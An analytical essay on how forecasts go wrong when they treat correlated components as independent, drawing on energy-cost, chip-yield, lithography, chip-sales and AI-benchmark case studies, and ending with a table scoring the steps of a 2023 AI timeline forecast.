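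A shared driver would produce that pattern. If the six forecasts had missed for unrelated reasons, some should have been too high and others too low. The pattern also means that the six technologies provide fewer than six separate tests. Meng and colleagues recommend that future methods account for correlations between technologies.

### Links between technologies

Way and colleagues handled much of this dependence through scenarios. They specified a fast transition to clean energy, a slow one and none, and forecast each technology's cost from its deployment in each scenario. In the fast transition, solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen equipment all expand, so their costs all fall further. The scenario acts as a common-cause factor, but it does not cover a shock that hits several technologies within one scenario, such as a rise in interest rates, unless the modeller also correlates the yearly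 shocks.

The approach lowers the estimated average cost of the transition (unit cost multiplied by deployment) because unit costs are lower when deployment is high. Way and colleagues found that the fast transition would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping the fossil-fuel system.

Recent energy models still leave out most links between technologies. In *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems*, Müller, Schöb and colleagues (2026) ran models of Germany and Great Britain 10,000 times each with random costs, efficiencies, fuel prices and demand. They used a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9 to link each technology's costs across model years, so an electrolyser that is cheap in 2030 is also likely to be cheap in 2035. They left correlations between the costs of different technologies to future research, including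 the risk that several technologies fall short together.

They also draw the gas price independently for each model year, although fuel prices persist and the model years are five years apart. Baumgärtner and Farmer use a year-to-year persistence of 0.88, taken from Way and colleagues' figures for fossil fuels, which implies a correlation of about 0.53 after five years. With that correlation, the spread of the average gas price over the five model years from 2025 to 2045 would be about 50% wider than with independent draws. Müller and colleagues find that the gas price affects solar, batteries, hydrogen and carbon removal, so leaving out persistence matters for much of the system.

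Their results may instead overstate the uncertainty in the mix of technologies. The amount of solar power that Germany builds by 2045 ranges from about 200 to 750 terawatt-hours a year, depending largely on how solar's cost compares with wind's. A driver that moved both costs together might narrow that range, as it did for the design of the Swiss energy system.

### The parts of an electricity price

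Baumgärtner and Farmer made the most detailed test of splitting up the cost itself. They collected national costs for solar in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68. The levelised cost of electricity is the average cost of generating one unit over a plant's lifetime:

cost per MWh = (investment × yearly share repaid to investors + yearly upkeep) ÷ yearly output

The average wind farm in their 2022 data cost $1,440 per kilowatt and produced 2.1 megawatt-hours a year from each kilowatt of capacity. If 9% of the investment goes to investors each year and 3% to upkeep, the electricity costs about $82 per megawatt-hour. Investment covers the equipment (solar panels or a wind turbine) and the balance of system, which is everything else, such as cables, foundations, labour and permits.

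| Component | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Falling 12% a year | Falling 4% a year |
| Balance of system | Falling 12% a year | No lasting fall |
| Financing | Constant at today's level | Constant at today's level |
| Yearly upkeep | 1% of investment | 3% of investment |
| Output per kilowatt | Constant for each country | Constant for each country |
| Median cost in 2050, per MWh | $8 | $43, with a floor of about $35 |

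Splitting up costs adds little to solar forecasts, because the two parts fall at the same rate and so the total does too. For wind, it changes the forecast. Suppose the turbine and the balance of system each cost $700 per kilowatt today. Total investment has fallen by about 3% a year, and extending that rate for 25 years gives about $650. Extending each part's trend separately gives about $950, because the turbine's cost falls to $250 while the balance of system stays at $700. The total falls more slowly as the turbine becomes a smaller share of it, and a single trend line cannot show this in advance.

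An earlier study, *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010), reached a similar result by splitting up the cost of US coal power from 1882 to 2006. Power stations' efficiency rose from under 3% to 32–34% by the 1960s, then stopped improving. Construction costs fell until 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. The price of coal fluctuated without a trend, so it sets a floor under the cost of coal power however cheap the stations become. A trend line fitted to the total cost in 1970 would have missed both this floor and the later rise in construction costs.

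The wind floor depends on the finding that wind's balance-of-system costs have not fallen. In their regressions, these costs fall by about 2% each time world wind capacity doubles, which they cannot distinguish from zero, whereas solar's fall by about 22%. The result held when they changed the assumed delay between ordering a turbine and finishing the wind farm.

They suggest that turbines got cheaper partly by getting bigger, and that bigger turbines are harder to install, which cancelled out the savings from installation experience. If so, the two costs are directly linked. If turbines stopped growing, their own cost might fall more slowly while installation became cheaper. A forecast in which the turbine cost keeps falling and the installation cost stays flat assumes that this trade-off continues for decades.

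### How the component errors combine

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast equipment and balance-of-system costs separately, then combine the errors as if they were independent to get a range for total investment. They had found no statistically significant correlation between yearly changes in the two for either solar or wind.

That check is weak evidence of independence. Data on solar's balance of system begin in 2000, which gives only about two dozen yearly changes. With so few, a correlation has to be above about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The researchers also usually calculate the balance of system by subtracting the equipment cost from total investment, so if they overestimate the price of panels in some year, they underestimate the rest by the same amount. This lowers the measured correlation and could hide a real positive link.

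They warn that their method may overstate the uncertainty about the total if the components are correlated, but this is true only if the correlation is negative. A positive correlation would make their range too narrow, though the effect is limited with just two components. If the two are equal in size and spread, a correlation of 0.4 widens the range of the total by 18%, and perfect correlation widens it by 41%.

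Financing probably matters more. The forecast ranges hold it constant, but interest rates rose sharply after 2022, and a rise affects solar and wind in the same country almost equally. If investors require an annual return two percentage points higher, electricity becomes about 22% more expensive from the average solar plant and about 17% more expensive from the average wind farm. But Baumgärtner and Farmer found that investment, financing and output vary almost independently across countries, which makes sense because technology, politics and weather have different causes.

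The out-of-sample tests don't settle whether the split forecast is more accurate than simpler models. On past electricity costs, the difference was not statistically significant because there was too little data. In simulations of technologies with two parts, forecasting the total did as well as forecasting the parts when both costs fell at the same rate, and slightly better with few years of data. When one part's cost had no trend, forecasting the parts was more accurate even with few years of data. But this simulation assumes that the flat cost stays flat, so it supports splitting up wind's costs if installation costs also stay flat, which is uncertain.

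The 42 national records of solar's balance-of-system cost carry about as much information as five independent ones. A correlation of only about 0.42 between every pair of countries would be enough to cause this. Subtracting the world average, which all the countries share, raised the equivalent number of independent records to 15. Models that gave each country its own learning rate forecast visibly worse than models with a single rate, because they fitted the noise in short records.

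### Independence or wrong assumptions?

No published study appears to measure how much of the error in solar forecasts came from treating linked components as independent and how much came from wrong central assumptions. Some evidence limits the possible answers.

Correlation over time can account for only some of the surprise. A forecaster in 2010 might have used the models' average cost decline of 2.6% a year as the central estimate, with Farmer and Lafond's range for solar panels around it. The chance of the 2020 cost being as low as it was would then be about 0.6% with independent yearly shocks and about 3% with correlated shocks, which is still unlikely. With a central estimate of a 10% decline a year, the actual cost would have been only about one standard deviation from the median in either case.

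Wrong starting costs explain much of the remaining disagreement between the models and the trends. More than 85% of the solar scenarios in the UN database have higher costs for 2040 than Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast for the same amount of deployment. Nearly all of them also started from 2020 costs that were too high, often because modellers had written the scenarios years earlier. When Baumgärtner and Farmer rescaled each scenario to the true 2020 cost, only 25% were above their median. This correction does not involve correlation, and it does not show which forecasts will be right about 2040 because it only compares forecasts with each other.

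It is harder to tell how much the feedback between cost and deployment contributed to the models' error. A modeller who fixes a cost path and then works out deployment treats linked components as separate, which makes the central estimate wrong. In the example with a 1.5% response to price, removing the feedback reduces the yearly fall in cost from 8.8% to 3.8%, a gap of the same order as the one between the models and the long-run trend. Because the response is assumed, the example shows only that the feedback could have been large enough to matter. Measuring its share would require re-running the old models from the correct starting costs, with the feedback on and then off, and without the floors and growth caps.

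## How far off were semiconductor forecasts that treated parts separately?

In chip manufacturing, it is possible to separate the error caused by assuming independence from other forecast errors, which nobody has done for solar forecasts. A factory prints many chips on each silicon wafer, and the yield is the share of those chips that work. Engineers can forecast the yield from the density of defects, then count the working chips a few weeks later.

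### Defects that cluster

A chip works only if no part of it has a fatal defect, so its surface resembles a long chain of steps that must all succeed. If a wafer has D fatal defects per square centimetre and a chip covers A square centimetres, the chip has AD defects on average. When defects fall independently, the number on each chip follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is:

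yield = e^(−AD)

In practice defects cluster, because a dirty machine or a bad batch of chemicals can spoil one wafer or region and spare the next. The local density is then a driver that all parts of a chip share. Engineers usually assume that it follows a gamma distribution with mean D, a curve with no negative values and a long right tail:

f(x) = b^α x^(α−1) e^(−bx) / Γ(α), where b = α/D

Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. A region with density x has a yield of e^(−Ax), and averaging over the densities, as with any common-cause factor, gives:

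yield = ∫ e^(−Ax) f(x) dx = b^α/Γ(α) × ∫ x^(α−1) e^(−(b+A)x) dx

The last integral equals Γ(α)/(b + A)^α. Γ(α) therefore cancels, which leaves (b/(b + A))^α, and replacing b with α/D gives:

yield = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

This is the negative binomial model, which Charles Stapper of IBM popularised. When α is high, the density varies little and the formula approaches the Poisson one, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. GlobalSino's online reference text *Electron microscopy* reports that values of α from 0.3 to 5 fit actual yield data well.

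| Average fatal defects per chip (AD) | Independent defects | Clustered, α = 2 | Clustered, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 30.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 2.8% | 21.8% |

The first row could describe a patch covering one hundredth of the chip in the third row. The two models give almost the same probability for the patch, so the marginal probabilities are sound. The gap between 13.5% and 25% comes from multiplying the probabilities of a hundred patches as if they were unrelated, so this is strictly an independence error. For a wafer of 60 chips with an average of five defects each, the Poisson model predicts 0.4 working chips and the clustered model with α = 2 predicts about five. A manufacturer who trusted the Poisson figure would overestimate the cost of each working chip twelvefold and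 might cancel a profitable product.

Factory data show errors in the same direction. *Yield Prediction for Integrated Circuits Manufacturing Through Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* compares four models on wafer maps from a manufacturer, and the Poisson model consistently underestimated the yield. Tegethoff and Chen (1995), in *A Clustered Yield Model for SMT Boards and MCM's*, tested a clustered model of circuit boards against manufacturing data and found that it predicted yield significantly better than a model with independent defects. The negative binomial model did better than the Poisson model in both studies, but it has one more adjustable number, so it would fit past data somewhat better even if defects clustered only slightly.

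*Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction*, a study of 77,000 IBM microprocessors, avoids much of this difficulty by examining what happened after the first test. Among chips that passed, those with many faulty neighbours failed early more often than those from cleaner regions. A manufacturer can therefore use the failures around a chip that passed to estimate its reliability and sort it accordingly.

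The Poisson model can also be too optimistic, depending on how engineers estimate defect density. If they use the model to work backwards from a chip with a 25% yield, they get an average of 1.39 defects per chip instead of the true 2. The model then predicts a 6% yield for a chip twice as large, compared with 11% under the clustered model, and a 50% yield for a chip half the size, compared with 44%.

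The clustered formula assumes that defect density is the same across a whole chip. If a large chip with five defects on average spans two regions whose densities are unrelated, its yield at α = 2 is 3.9%, not the 8.2% the formula gives. The forecaster has to decide how many components share each driver, as with investment and regulation in a chain of steps.

### The receding limit of optical lithography

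Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. From 1977, industry experts predicted that this process, optical lithography, would soon reach its limit and that X-rays or electron beams would replace it. Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) draws on interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to explain why the predicted limit kept falling, from 1.44 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in the late 1970s to about 0.2 when she wrote.

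The experts started from a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process. The experts assumed a k₁ of 1, a shortest usable wavelength of 0.24 micrometres and a largest aperture of 0.167, which gives 1.44 micrometres.

They had two reasons for the aperture figure. The machines of the time focused light with mirrors, and their makers could hardly go beyond 0.167. Larger apertures also reduce the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp, which is 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture². Chipmakers wanted a depth three times the smallest feature, and with k₁ at 1 that also limits the aperture to 0.167. Each reason alone was enough to produce the limit, so removing only one of them would not have helped:

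| What changes from the 1977 assumptions | Largest usable aperture | Smallest feature, micrometres |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Lens makers can reach 0.50 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Chipmakers accept a depth equal to the smallest feature | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Both of these | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Both, and k₁ falls to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

All three changes happened. Machines with refracting lenses appeared in 1978, and Nikon and Canon then made several breakthroughs in lens design. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature. Better resists and process control reduced k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories.

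This is a neglected interaction, because the experts were combining physical quantities, not probabilities. Someone who varied one assumption at a time would have concluded that the limit was firm. There was also a shared driver, since Henderson reports that chipmakers put more effort into managing focus as the machines neared their supposed limits. But she chose the case because the technology lasted unexpectedly long, so it does not show how often predicted limits fail.

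The predicted limit also affected investment. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but optical machines kept improving, and by the early 1990s X-ray machines had to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. The engineer Fabian Pease concluded from this that a new technology must be ten times better than the old one to displace it.

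The experts of 1994 also wrongly expected optical lithography to be replaced in the most advanced factories within three or four years, at feature sizes of around 0.2 micrometres. Chipmakers kept using it by moving to a wavelength of 0.193 micrometres and putting water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture to 1.35. With the process factor k₁ at about 0.28, a single exposure can print features of 0.04 micrometres, and repeated exposures can print finer ones.

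Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, with a wavelength of 0.0135 micrometres, is now used for the finest layers. In the early 2000s, Intel and other backers hoped to use it in production by about 2007. Samsung began doing so in 2018 and TSMC in 2019, more than ten years late. EUV needed a strong enough light source, nearly flawless mirrors and masks, and new resists, all at the same time, so the date depended on whichever took longest. Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* describes treating lithography as a tool instead of a system of many parts as a "classic error" of earlier decades. The forecast date for EUV also depended on progress in optical lithography, because each improvement in optical machines made EUV less urgent.

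### Clock speeds in the industry's roadmap

The chip industry published joint targets in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), including one for clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. The early clock speed targets were close to actual speeds. The 1999 edition's target for 2001 was 2.1 gigahertz, and manufacturers were reaching that speed, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). Its target for 2004 was 3.5 gigahertz, close to the speed of the fastest desktop processors that year.

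The table continues the comparison with figures from the 2001 edition, which Kahng (2002) reproduces, and from ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) and *Executive Summary* (2007). The last column gives approximate speeds of fast desktop processors. All figures are in gigahertz.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition | Built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 | 4.2 | – | 3.8 |
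| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 4 |
| 2018 | – | 53.2 | 10.7 | 5 |

A few IBM server and mainframe processors ran faster, at up to about 5.5 gigahertz, but the 2003 projection for 2018 was still about ten times too high.

The cause was heat, which a processor produces from the electricity it uses and the computer has to remove just as fast. The power needed is roughly proportional to the number of transistors switching, the capacitance of each (the charge it stores per volt), the clock speed and the square of the voltage. The 2003 edition has projections for most of these. Between 2003 and 2018, clock speed was to rise 18-fold, and the number of transistors on a processor was to rise 32-fold, doubling every three years. The voltage was to fall from 1.2 to 0.7 volts, which reduces its square to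 about a third. If the capacitance of each transistor had fallen to a sixth, roughly in line with its length, and the same share of transistors had kept switching, power would have risen about 30-fold. A separate table in the same edition allowed it only to double, from 149 to 300 watts.

Each projection might have been achievable alone, but they could not all come true unless most of the chip sat idle. In the 2007 edition, the design group took power into account and reduced projected clock growth from 17% to 8% a year to keep chips within 200 watts, although the group that forecast transistors still expected their speed to grow by about 17% a year. Even 8% was too high, and by 2011 manufacturers had turned to putting several processor cores on each chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance*, published that year, has a chapter on how power had come to limit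 the growth of computing performance.

This case also involves a neglected interaction. A chip can give off only so much heat, so the more transistors are active, the lower its maximum clock speed. Adding a common factor for general progress that raises both would have made the forecast worse, because it would have made it more likely that both reach their highest values at once, which the heat limit rules out. The roadmap's figures were also partly targets, meant to show engineers where they needed solutions, so the industry's private expectations were less wrong than the misses suggest.

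### Chip sales in the AI boom

Forecasts of chip sales add up segments such as logic chips, which do the computing, and memory chips, which store data. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an organisation of chip companies, publishes them twice a year. In June 2024 WSTS (2024) forecast sales of $611 billion for that year. Late in 2024 it forecast $697 billion for 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Main facts about global semiconductor market in 2024 and 2025*. The 2026 forecast comes from WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025), and the 2025 results come from its *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Because 2026 is not over, the table uses the December estimates for that year in *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

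| | Logic growth, forecast | Logic growth, outcome | Memory growth, forecast | Memory growth, outcome | Total forecast, $ billion | Total outcome, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11% | 21% | 77% | 79% | 611 | 631 |
| 2025 | 17% | 39% | 13% | 39% | 697 | 796 |
| 2026 | 31% | 55% | 28% | 345% | 975 | 1,803 |

The forecast growth rates for 2026 compare the forecast with actual sales in 2025.

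Every forecast was too low for both logic and memory chips, as would happen if the forecasts had neglected a shared driver. AI is the obvious candidate, because AI computers need both kinds of chip. Gartner (2026) attributes 36.5% of this year's chip revenue to AI data centres and expects that share to exceed 53% by 2030. Logic and memory beat their 2025 forecasts by similar amounts, but in 2026 logic sales are about 19% above the forecast and memory sales are about three and a half times the forecast, so memory accounts for almost 90% of the error in the total.

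Most of the rise in memory sales must come from higher prices, because manufacturers cannot quadruple their output in a year. SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' trade association, expects spending on wafer-processing equipment to grow by only 23% this year. Prices jump when demand exceeds what factories can produce. A correlation between logic and memory cannot represent that jump, since the same AI demand raised logic sales much less.

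The evidence is weaker for packaging, the mounting and connecting of finished chips. SEMI links rising investment in packaging, logic and memory to AI, but equipment orders measure manufacturers' plans more than packaging sales. SEMI's equipment forecasts have also been too low, though by much less. In late 2024, SEMI (2024) predicted $123 billion of wafer-processing equipment sales in 2026, and the current forecast is $143.9 billion.

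Dependence between parts affects only the range of a forecast for their sum. The WSTS forecasts are single numbers without ranges, so they do not show an error from assuming independence. If a reader had given the 2026 forecasts for logic ($391 billion) and memory ($295 billion) a standard deviation of 20% each, the standard deviation of their sum would have been $98 billion with independent errors and $137 billion with errors that always moved together. The two segments exceeded the forecast by about $800 billion, which is far outside either range.

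Successive forecasts for 2026 have also kept rising, from $975 billion in December 2025 to $1,511 billion in June and $1,803 billion in December. In August, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) put the figure at $1,655 billion by combining the latest sales with the growth rates from June. If forecasters had used all the information they had, their next revision would have been as likely to be down as up. The run of upward revisions suggests that they expected each surge to end soon, although one boom is too little evidence to show a habit. The newest WSTS forecast has memory and logic both growing by about 50% in 2027, so a fall in AI spending would hit both at once.

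## Do AI capabilities share a common driver?

Forecasts about AI often depend on several capabilities arriving together. For example, a forecast that AI will automate scientific research may depend on AI being able to write software, prove theorems and work unsupervised for weeks. The one-factor formula can account for a driver that all three share, but only if the forecaster knows ρ, the strength of the link. Most of the evidence on ρ comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

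### How closely benchmark scores agree

Epoch AI ranked AI models on each of 17 benchmarks (15 according to its method note) and compared the rankings. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

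Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a similar set of scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what is left. The first component captures about half the variance, and all its weights are positive, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. The second component, whose share of the variance Epoch AI doesn't give, was barely distinguishable from noise. Its weights are positive for tests of agents that operate computers and negative for video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

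The first component's share of variance is hard to compare between studies because it depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of K benchmarks has correlation r, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Five unrelated benchmarks give a share of 20%, and five that correlate at 0.7 give 76%. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which probably inflated the first component's share.

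### Where a single factor falls short

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure that gives each model one general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. General ability rose reliably with model size, but only one of the six specific abilities, the one for a knowledge test, rose much. Models tuned to follow instructions had much higher specific ability in instruction following and tended to have lower specific ability in informal reasoning. A developer's choices can therefore push two capabilities in opposite directions.

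An August 2026 version of Epoch AI's index replaces its single score with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests, and includes human scores. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale cannot rank people and models together. The best models outscore every human group in science but still score below experts on abstract puzzles.

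The four-score version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated fits produced different sets of four abilities until the researchers assumed that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. That assumption makes the abilities more likely to rise together, so the fit is poor evidence of whether they do.

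In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor is weakening. He collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks and analysed four of the benchmarks separately for successive release periods. The first component's share of the variance was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that. However, the last group has only four models, compared with eight and seven in the other two, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a share of about 60%. Benchmarks also stop separating models once most models score above 90%, which lowers the correlations whatever is driving progress. With all periods pooled, the share stays above 90%.

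A single factor predicts a model's benchmark scores well. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) from a July 2026 leaderboard of 12 benchmarks. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on a test of professional or agentic work. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the extra factors made the forecast worse with some prediction methods.

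### The time-trend trap

Forecasters can't use any of these correlations directly. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children because both grow with age. Similarly, one of Epoch AI's benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank models released that far apart in the same order.

A forecaster who estimates the chance of each capability arriving by 2030 has already allowed for the general upward trend. The remaining question is whether surprises move together. If coding turns out to be a year ahead of its trend in 2028, is mathematics likely to be ahead too? Suppose that release date explains a share s of the variance in every benchmark. Then:

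raw correlation = s + (1 − s) × correlation between surprises

With a raw correlation of 0.73, the correlation between surprises is 0.46 if release date explains half the variance in each benchmark (s = 0.5), 0.33 if s is 0.6, and zero if s is 0.73. Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks, so a raw correlation of 0.73 is compatible with almost anything from a moderate link between surprises to none.

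Three studies removed a trend from the scores and measured what was left. Krakauer and Zhu removed the effect of release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) removed the effect of model size from scores on the parts of a hard reasoning benchmark.

| Study | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
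| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation, five benchmarks | about 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share, five benchmarks | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Krakauer compares his 0.71 with a raw figure of 0.82, but the 0.82 is an average over a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks, a 90% share implies roughly 0.87.

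The general factor is weaker in every row but does not disappear. Zhu estimates a 15-point fall, with a 95% interval that runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24 points.

When Krakauer also removed the first component itself, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He took this as a sign of specialised skills under the general one, but the subtraction alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The first component was close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, and subtracting the average from five scores makes the remainders add up to zero.

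### Do surprises at the frontier move together?

Even the corrected figures may overstate the correlation that matters for forecasting when AI will first be able to do something. Such a forecast depends on record scores, but the figures compare models of the same age, including small ones that fall below the trend on every benchmark because their developers spent little on them. Including these models produces a positive correlation even if record scores in coding and mathematics rise above their trends at unrelated times.

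The right test would measure how far the record score for each capability is above or below its trend each quarter, and check whether these gaps coincide across capabilities. No published study appears to have done this. Three years of quarterly data would also give only twelve observations, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Surveys that ask people to forecast several benchmarks for the same date, as one did for 2025, show whether the forecasts erred in the same direction, but each date gives only one observation of the shared driver.

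The closest evidence comes from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around then on several of its measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. The unexpected speedup therefore appeared in most of the measures but not all, and it is a single event.

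The record also contains no lasting fall in AI investment, just as the mortgage data from 1995 to 2002 contained no national fall in house prices. If funding ran out, several capabilities might stall together, but correlations between benchmark scores since 2019 can't show how strong that link would be.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. Both explanations predict similar benchmark scores. But if the abilities are separate, a shortage of money would force developers to choose between them, and progress on one could come at the expense of another. Claude models are strong at agentic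 work but not as strong at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI treats as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

### What could move several capabilities at once

The main candidates are computing power, investment, better algorithms and AI's own help with research. All of them have grown for years, so the time-trend trap applies here too: their rising together does not show that one causes another. Direct links between them are more informative. Revenue, for example, pays for more computing power, and according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The change to reasoning models also combined several drivers within a few months, as developers used more computing power to answer questions and more reinforcement learning (training by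 trial and reward).

Such overlaps make it hard to separate the drivers' effects. For the 58 models whose training compute Zhu knew, removing release date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu's likely explanation is that later models are also larger, so date and compute account for much of the same variation.

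The strongest recent evidence for a driver that could affect many capabilities is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and estimated that progress there has about doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

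An acceleration of this kind shifts many dates at once. A capability that was four years away at the old pace would arrive in about two years at 1.9 times that pace, in three years at 1.3 times and in 16 months at three times. Someone who forecasts five capabilities with an independent error for each leaves out the uncertainty about the pace that all five share.

The index is a single number, though, so its growth does not show whether coding, science and other skills sped up equally. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work. METR also could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

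METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, most of which it attributes to AI's help with research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how large that help would have to be. It treats progress as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements. If each supplied half of past progress and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Algorithmic progress needs researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally and the computing power doesn't change, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, since the square root of nine is three. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times as much labour at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten times by now, because new ideas get harder to find.

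However, computing power for experiments is unlikely to stay fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes labour four times as productive, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast with the same compute, and four times as fast if compute also quadruples. Tadepalli counts the extra compute as a separate cause, which lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to under 50%.

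Much of his disagreement with METR is about how much of the acceleration comes from AI's help with research and how much from research compute. These causes are linked, so a forecaster should not treat them as independent inputs, whatever the split. But the split matters for predicting what would end the acceleration, because a funding cut would reduce compute sooner than it would undo what AI already contributes to research.

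The evidence that one driver moves the whole field is weaker. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making its recent progress look too fast, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the gap is real, part of the driver is specific to Anthropic, and forecasters predicting the best model from any developer should not assume that every developer will speed up as much.

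## How have AI timeline forecasts built from steps fared?

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability level often combine several capabilities with chips, money and politics. If AI speeds up its own development, many of these parts change together. Two such forecasts have drawn detailed criticism. A 2023 essay multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, and a 2025 model adds up the time needed to close seven gaps in skill.

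### Ten steps to 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Position in December 2026 |
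|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for nearly all human work | 60% | Undecided, but progress has beaten most forecasts |
| AI that learns faster than people do | 40% | Undecided |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | Undecided, though AI is already cheap at tasks it can do |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Undecided |
| Far more chips and electric power | 46% | Undecided, but chip output is rising fast |
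| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Undecided |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Undecided |
| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | None so far |

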